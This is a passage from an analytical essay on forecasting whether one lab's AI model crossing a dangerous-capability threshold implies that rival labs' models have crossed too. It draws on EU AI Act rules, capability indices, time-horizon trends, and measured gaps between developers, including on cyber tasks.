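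In the hierarchical model, each run has its own forecast, so the runs themselves don't have to be exchangeable. It is enough that nobody could have predicted which run would beat its forecast by more.

Every training run belongs to many groups, which can support different forecasts. Suppose four of the ten tested models with about as much compute as B's new run have crossed the threshold, as have all three models trained with the same new method, but none of B's five earlier models has. Someone could defend a 40%, 100% or 0% chance that the new run will produce a model that crosses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but at the AI frontier the narrowest class may contain only the model that has just crossed.

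Alaga and Schuett left open which criteria should decide whether two models are similar enough for a joint pause. The possible criteria differ in what they predict and in who can check them.

| Criterion | What it helps to predict | Main weakness | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | General level of capability | Labs differ in how much capability they get from it | Roughly, from hardware |
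| Date | How far public methods had come | Ignores the size of a lab's budget | Yes, for released models |
| Architecture | Whether a design innovation applies | Hard to quantify, and many leading models share a basic design | Rarely |
| Training method | Whether a breakthrough applies | Often secret just when it matters most | Rarely, at first |
| Developer | Effects of private data, tools and staff | Models from one developer can differ widely | Yes |

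Compute and date are natural to use in a forecast, because they rank runs before anyone tests them. But they don't explain why lab A beat its forecast, and the training method is probably the best guide to that. In late 2024, an outsider trying to work out which models might match OpenAI's o1 would have learned more by asking which labs were training reasoning models than by comparing compute. Unfortunately, the criteria that outsiders can check most easily are mostly the ones that belong in the forecast, while only the companies can see the ones that would show whether other runs would also beat their forecasts.

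### How EU rules draw the line

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints, a model has such capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators can apply this definition without testing a model, because Article 51, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The article also lets the Commission change that figure.

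A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse way to group comparable runs every year. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. In their statement of July 2025, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

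A group that wide includes models so different in capability that any forecaster could rank them. If the strongest crosses a biology threshold, that is a poor reason to suspect that a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP would cross it too. The drafting chairs suggested several changes, including a higher compute threshold, a quick way for companies to contest the presumption, and criteria based on capability.

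The Code itself contains a much narrower comparison. A company can do less work on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already known to be safe, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each type of risk. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has the report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 qualifies without this.
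2. The company has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a test of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
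3. No known difference between the two models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, is likely to raise the risk materially.

If the new model passes, the company can skip testing by outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give them access after release. If it passes for every risk, the company also does not have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

The condition about insight largely limits the comparison to a company's own models. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing its own models well enough. For anyone else's model, it would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters, which rivals do not share. Even a model with downloadable parameters may not qualify, because the parameters don't reveal how its developer trained it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the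 rule with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the largest of the three, is safe, and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it has very little left to do for the smaller models.

This inference is mostly careful. It applies a conclusion about a stronger model to one that scores no higher, and the Code calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error and missing information. The exemption for older models is weaker, because it lets a company treat a model as safe if it was on sale before July 2025 and nothing has since given reason for concern. That record is some evidence of safety, but less than a full assessment would give.

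### Whether danger carries over as safety does

The Code has no matching category of "similarly dangerous" models, but its logic partly implies one. If a model must be safe whenever a stronger and otherwise similar model is safe, then finding that the weaker model is dangerous means the stronger one cannot be safe either.

The probabilities in the earlier example follow the same pattern. Lab A's model, which is stronger, starts at 45%, and the model lab B trained with a tenth of the compute starts at 21%.

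| Test result | Effect on the other model |
|---|---|
| B, the weaker model, crosses | A rises from 45% to 77% |
| A, the stronger model, crosses | B rises from 21% to 36% |
| A, the stronger model, falls short | B drops from 21% to 9% |
| B, the weaker model, falls short | A drops from 45% to 37% |

A crossing by the weaker model affects the odds about twice as much as a crossing by the stronger one. A regulator who wants to extend a finding of danger to untested runs therefore has the best case against runs that should be at least as strong as the model that crossed, and compute helps to identify those runs.

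METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt, and METR does not present it as its view of an ideal policy. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a threshold for biological risk. Under the template, a developer presumes that any of its own models that scores similarly to those three on biological benchmarks has reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows otherwise. The developer would therefore presume its model dangerous because of other companies' findings, although those companies found only that their models might be dangerous.

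Under the Code, some evidence of danger in one company's model also affects other companies, but in a different way. A signatory must take account of what it knows about "similar models", which it may identify from public information alone. A serious incident or near miss involving such a model can oblige the signatory to reassess its own safety framework and update its report. The Code's examples don't specifically mention a rival's test result, but they include any development that suggests a company's own assessment is materially inaccurate. A crossing by a comparable model could well qualify. Even then, the signatory would have to reassess its own model, not presume it dangerous.

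If one of a company's reference models loses its status, for instance because new tests reveal a dangerous capability, the company must within six months either find another reference model or apply the full requirements to every model that relied on the old one. Six months is a long time at the frontier, where models have recently gained about 7 points on the ECI over that period.

There are good reasons to treat findings of safety and threshold crossings somewhat differently. A finding of safety under the Code covers a model together with its safeguards, whereas a crossing concerns capability alone, so a rival's model could have the same capability and still be acceptable to release. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Wrongly presuming that a model is safe may leave a dangerous capability undiscovered, while wrongly presuming that it is dangerous burdens its developer with some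 testing and delay, or a good deal more if the presumption triggers a pause. These differences are reasons to require different levels of probability before acting, but they don't justify leaving the estimate for a comparable model unchanged after a crossing.

Both the Code's comparison and METR's template also require benchmark scores from the model in question. A company can get those for a finished model much faster than it can complete a full assessment. For an unfinished or hidden run, a regulator can only forecast the scores.

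## What capability trends predict before anyone tests

A forecast for an unfinished run has to come from earlier models. The best models have improved fairly steadily with time and compute, so an outsider who knows roughly when a run will finish and how much compute it uses can estimate how capable the resulting model will be. That estimate is the forecast in the hierarchical model, and past forecast errors give some idea of what σ should be.

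### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track capability for long, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's ECI uses the same method with different units.

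The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. S is the logistic function, which runs from 0% to 100% and gives 50% when C equals D. If α is 5, a model scores 8% when its capability is half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty and 92% when it is half a unit above.

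Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a least-squares fit can estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scores alone don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so they set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

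The capability of the best models rises in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), even though the capability calculation uses no release dates.

A single score doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The 38 benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Forecasts of a dangerous capability based on the ECI therefore need a wider margin of error, because a model can be better or worse at hacking than its general capability suggests.

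### A forecast from date and compute

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. Only three model families, all generations of Meta's Llama, had enough results. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's pace. With compute held fixed, better methods added about 0.3 units a year, but the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

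Suppose lab B's run will finish six months after the release of today's best model and will use a third as much compute as that model did. Six months of better methods add 0.15 units, and the smaller compute budget subtracts 0.18, so the forecast puts B's model about one month of progress behind today's best. The Llama 2 figures alone would put it two months behind, and the Llama 3.1 figures alone would put it a month and a half ahead.

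This forecast treats lab B as average for its compute, although Mertens and colleagues found large differences between developers in their regression. For a hidden run, uncertainty about compute may be the bigger problem. If an outsider can estimate the compute only to within a factor of ten, that alone gives the forecast a range of about eight months.

The trend can also change. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year adds an error of only about two and a half months to a one-year forecast, but it assumes a constant pace. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one change of pace, the best fit showed progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecast made then at the old pace would have been 0.34 units too low a year later, or about six months of progress at the new pace.

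A forecast based on all the data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, did better and was only slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model, whichever lab made it, so most of the forecast's error is in the shared component.

### Time horizons for software and cyber tasks

Time horizons are easier to interpret than the ECI, which doesn't show what a model can do at a given level. The evaluation group METR introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty in human time, and the model usually works much faster than the human.

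The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this method to hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In each self-contained task, a model has to find and exploit a security weakness. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. At the stricter success rate of 80% that AISI used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

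AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The cap makes results comparable over time, but the results understate what models can do. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would do better with even more. But without the 2.5 million cap, the newest models succeed so often, even on the longest tasks, that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

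AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. For software, METR (2026) gave a long-run doubling time of about 7 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit to more recent models gives a doubling time of 129 days.

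| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | not given |
| Software, after 2023 | 4.2 months | 3.4 to 5.2 months (95% interval) |
| Cyber, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | not given |
| Cyber, since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months (leaving out any one model) |

AISI made its own estimate for software from METR's data, using the 80% success rate and models since late 2024, and also got 4.2 months. The agreement is some evidence that the two skills advance together, though many of the same models are in both datasets.

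Leaving out a single model changes the estimated cyber doubling time much less than the revision from 8 to 4.7 months did. Depending on which model is left out, the estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, and forecasts for a year ahead differ by about two and a half months of progress across that range. The revision moved the same forecast by about five months.

The growth rate of time horizons is also better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress. Such an error matters little when comparing two labs on the same tasks, because it affects both, but it matters more if a regulator has set a fixed threshold, such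 as tasks that take an expert 40 hours.

### How wide the error should be

A forecast recorded in advance gives some idea of σ. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, that spread corresponds to a σ of about 3.5 months, slightly less than the 4 months in the worked examples.

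Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At the recent pace, one more doubling would have brought the frontier to 24 hours around June, six months earlier than forecast, a miss of about 1.7 standard deviations. One miss is weak evidence, but it suggests that a standard deviation of 4 months is, if anything, too small for a forecast a year ahead.

Nobody can check precisely when the frontier reached 24 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially,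 but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

### When a crossing is ahead of the trend

If the forecaster's trend predicted that lab A's model would cross the threshold, the crossing hardly changes the estimate for lab B. Whether the crossing was predicted depends on which trend the forecaster used.

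Suppose the best cyber time horizon was one hour in November 2025, and six months later lab A's model crosses a threshold with a time horizon of 150 minutes. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 8 months expected 101 minutes, so A's model is 4.6 months ahead of that forecast. A second forecaster, who assumed 4.7 months, expected 145 minutes, so the model is roughly on schedule. If each had forecast the same time horizon for lab B's model as for A's, and ρ = 0.5, the first now raises the estimate for B's model from 101 to 123 minutes and the second from 145 to 148. The first forecaster updates far more but still has the lower estimate, and much of that update only makes up for an outdated trend.

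The next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both of its trends. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it couldn't accurately measure how far above the trends the models were.

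A model could be 7 months ahead of the trend for several reasons, and they lead to different estimates for other labs. Each entry in the table is the expected lead over the old trend, assuming that a faster pace means twice the old one and that nothing spreads from one lab to another.

| Explanation | Other labs now | Same lab in six months | Other labs in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a single run | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
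| Lasting one-off gain at this lab | 0 months | 7 months | 0 months |
| This lab has become faster | 0 months | 13 months | 0 months |
| One-off gain across the field | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| The whole field has become faster | 7 months | 13 months | 13 months |

Testing another lab's model can narrow this down now, but distinguishing a one-off gain from a faster pace of progress takes time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from different companies, which is a reason to take the last two rows seriously.

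There is also evidence that one lab has become faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. Rivals would get the same boost only if they had similarly capable models and used them as heavily. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so it evidently believes that rivals don't know all of it yet.

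A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fitted well.

This acceleration may count as a crossing. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it, whereas Anthropic has said only that it may do so imminently. Extrapolating the old trend could not have predicted such a crossing, because the threshold is defined as a break in that trend. A forecast for another lab would have to start from how much of its research AI does.

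Statistical tests for faster AI progress are still weak. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a forecaster's probability that the pace had doubled from 20% to about 40%.

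Being ahead of the trend is also harder to measure than being behind it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so whether a gain was a leap depends on the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, for example, that in METR's data, going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

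When a model is behind, its gap in months is the same on any scale that ranks models in the same order. For example, a model that matches the best model of six months ago is six months behind on all such scales. If a model beats all earlier ones, no earlier model matches it, so its lead in months depends on how the forecaster extrapolates.

### Steady progress can produce a sudden crossing

Researchers have long debated emergence, the idea that AI systems acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. Ho and colleagues cite David Owen's 2024 finding that benchmark performance is moderately predictable from compute. They also cite a later point by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that how predictable performance is depends on the metric.

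Modest improvement in a model's success rate per step can look like a sudden new ability when only completed attacks are counted. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's simulated attacks does, and a model must complete all of them. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.90, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 0.95 per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 72% of the time.

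The jump is more than a quirk of scoring. Danger thresholds often depend on success at the whole task, because an attacker may gain little from a model that fails at the last step. Partial progress is more useful for forecasting, since it can rise while the success rate is still zero. AISI records how many steps each model completes, which gives forecasters data to extrapolate from before the first full success.

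Recent results include both gradual and abrupt gains. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that progress on METR's tasks in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate but included no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up training. In cyber, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model never succeeded and its successors succeeded in every completed run. Either steady progress on individual steps or a real leap in capability could produce that change.

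### Capabilities without a trend

For many dangerous capabilities, forecasters have trends only for parts of the task. AISI found that models first outperformed PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions in 2024 and kept improving. But when it published those results, models still struggled to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Forecasters can't tell from a trend in answering questions when a model will be able to do the whole task.

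Benchmark trends can also predict too early a date for a capability in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies found in real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at the recent pace. Nobody has shown that the same gap applies to real attacks, but the predicted date for crossing a threshold needs a wider margin of error if the threshold is defined by real-world harm rather than a test score.

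Instead of extrapolating a trend, an evaluator could compare what a task demands with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. They used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly, and their predictions were better than those of other methods on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. An evaluator could rate a dangerous task in the same way. However, the method needs results from the model itself, so for an unfinished run the evaluator would first have to forecast the model's abilities. The evidence for the method also comes from benchmark questions, which are much simpler than long attacks.

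If nobody knows how hard a capability is to reach, forecasters can learn a lot from the first crossing. Suppose labs A and B have equally strong models, and a forecaster's best guess is that a certain attack needs a model 12 months more advanced, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Each lab's model may also deviate from the forecast independently, with a standard deviation of 4 months. Each model has a 17% chance of being capable of the attack. If A's model is found capable, the chance for B's model rises to 74%, mainly because the attack is probably easier for both labs than the forecaster thought. In the hierarchical model, uncertainty about the difficulty belongs to the shared component, so ρ is 0.9 here.

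The 74% figure assumes that the attack doesn't depend on anything unique to A. Without earlier crossings of the same kind, the forecaster has no record of how often that assumption holds.

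## How far apart different developers' models are

Two training runs with the same date and compute can still produce models that are months apart in capability, because some developers get more from their compute than others and models from the same developer also differ. The wider this spread, the less we can infer about one lab's untested run from another lab's model crossing the threshold.

### Compute, developer and individual model

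The most detailed estimate comes from Mertens and colleagues, whose 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. After correcting each score p for guessing, they converted it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. Their regression is

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

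Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to a score's log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone. The regression estimates a separate developer effect for each of ten large companies and groups the remaining developers by size. The model effect is the variation that compute, period and developer don't explain.

Mertens and colleagues compared the terms by adding them to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit (a Shapley decomposition). Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers explain 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the ten large companies, compute explains 45% and 36% is specific to individual models. The developers' share reaches 34% only in a narrower sample of large or small models, where compute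 varies less.

Any effect can also be expressed as a compute factor, 10^(effect/0.79). The table compares some of the large companies with small developers.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
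| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |

Microsoft's lead may be related to the small size of its models, since there is weak evidence that developers of smaller models get more from their compute. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the companies that matter most for a frontier crossing, differ by a factor of only about two, and the standard errors are too large to rank them reliably.

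### Why rivals can differ even though compute drives the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That figure describes how the best models reached their scores, not why two rival models differ, so it does not imply that differences between labs are small.

Their example runs from Llama 2 70B, the top model in their data in 2023, to GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The best score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold and contributed +2.9, while shared progress contributed +0.7 and developer effects +0.3. The model effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 performed less well for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. That shortfall is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute, but the 5,000-fold increase largely obscures it.

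Rival labs that train at the same time have much more similar compute budgets. If lab A uses twice as much compute as lab B, its advantage is only 0.24 in log-odds. A typical model effect is about twice that, so the lab with less compute will often have the better model.

### The spread in months

After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. On a bell curve those two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is

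log₁₀(41) / 2.56 ≈ 0.63

The standard deviation is a factor of about 4 in effective compute, or 0.5 in log-odds. Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was worth about eight months of progress, so the standard deviation is equivalent to roughly five months.

Five months is probably too wide a spread for frontier models. Many of the 809 entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so a "model effect" often reflects a choice about fine-tuning rather than a separate training run. Errors in the compute figures also inflate the spread, and Mertens and colleagues had only outside estimates of compute for large proprietary models. They also assume that each developer's effect stays constant, so if a company gets better over time, the improvement ends up in its model effects, even though two runs it carried out in the same month would share that improvement.

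For a dangerous capability, though, the spread could be wider than on a general benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. That implies a standard deviation of a factor of about 8, or seven months. They suggest that some developers may have aimed specifically at mathematics. A company could similarly improve its models' hacking or biology skills, on purpose or as a by-product of training them for software work.

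More recent models also have uneven abilities. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, used the coding scores of 34 models to predict their scores on graduate-level science questions. Google's models scored 5.5 percentage points higher in science than predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. But knowing the developer would not have been enough to predict a model's science score, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below its prediction and Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, scored about 3 points above its own. Most of the scores come from the companies themselves, and the sample is small.

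The data in Mertens and colleagues' regression end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models, because nobody had published how much compute those models use while answering, and the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Labs have since come to rely heavily on reasoning, and the regression can't show whether that has made them more alike or less.

### Flagship models are closer together

The best public models from different companies are much closer to one another than a five-month standard deviation would imply. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI gives ECI scores of 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 155.1 for Meta's Muse Spark. All four came out between February and April. The frontier advances about 14 points a year, so the standard deviation of these scores equals about a month and a half of progress. Some of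 that spread may be noise, since each score has an uncertainty interval of 10 to 12 points.

Selection probably explains much of the difference. A company has little reason to launch a flagship clearly worse than its rivals' models. It can keep training a disappointing model or never release it, so the released flagships are the runs that went well enough. Mertens and colleagues' data, by contrast, include many small models that nobody meant to compete at the frontier.

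The choice between the two figures greatly affects the estimate for an untested model. Suppose the shared variance is 8, as in the earlier worked example, both labs' forecasts are 3 months below the threshold, and lab A's model scores 5 months above the threshold. Lab A's result raises the probability that lab B's model has the capability from 30% to 42% if developer and run effects together have a standard deviation of 5 months, and from 17% to 95% if their standard deviation is 1.5 months. The narrower figure fits a finished flagship that its developer is about to launch. The wider one is safer for an unfinished or hidden run, because nobody has yet screened out the failures.

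Even developers' flagship models can quickly diverge in capability. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, tying with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported, also in *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That put Google's model 8 points behind, or about seven months at the pace of the past two years.

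### Open-weight and Chinese models

The forecast should include any predictable lag between two groups of developers, so only the variation around that lag counts as spread. With the main inputs from the earlier example (σ = 4 months, ρ = 0.5), a 5-month margin at A raises the probability for an equally strong rival from 23% to 61%. The probability rises from 4% to 19% for a lab four months behind, and from 0.6% to 4% for a lab seven months behind. If its lag stays the same, the lab four months behind will have a model with a 61% chance four months later.

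The best-documented gap is between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or six months if catching up requires a strictly higher score than the closed model's.

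The same comparison gives an average gap of 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11). At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, so the headline figure of four months is somewhat low for a forecast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points on 1 September, and also used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the same as the gap between open-weight and closed models. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, however, because some American companies also publish their models' parameters.

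Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every American lab is ahead of every Chinese one.

Some of the variation in these lags comes from when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day each day, although the model stayed the same. Lags measured on the day of release are easier to compare. For the five releases that Raschka lists, from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to Ergo, they range from 64 to 175 days, with an average of three and a half months and a standard deviation of one and a half months. All five were flagships, so this spread, like the one among closed models, leaves out runs that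 went badly.

The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. An internet forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. Some of the difference may also come from technical faults at the outside companies that run open-weight models for private tests. Evaluators usually keep dangerous-capability tests private, so a lag measured on public benchmarks probably makes an untested open-weight model look closer to a threshold than it is.

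### The gap on hacking tests

Cyber is the only dangerous capability for which several groups have measured the gap directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

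DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a bigger difference between narrow tasks and the simulated attack. It matched a closed model from five months earlier on the narrow tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Still, if crossing the threshold depends on completing a whole attack, a rival model's score on narrow tasks may make the model look closer to crossing than it is.

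A single public benchmark can hide the gap between developers' models. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was behind both on ExploitBench, where a model has to develop working attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the same model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

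The most recent result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the lag of open-weight models had broadly held. In July it had warned that past lags might not predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with that spring's large jumps in cyber capability, but they caught up with Mythos 5, at least, about as fast as the earlier lags would have suggested.

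### Unreleased models hide the true gap

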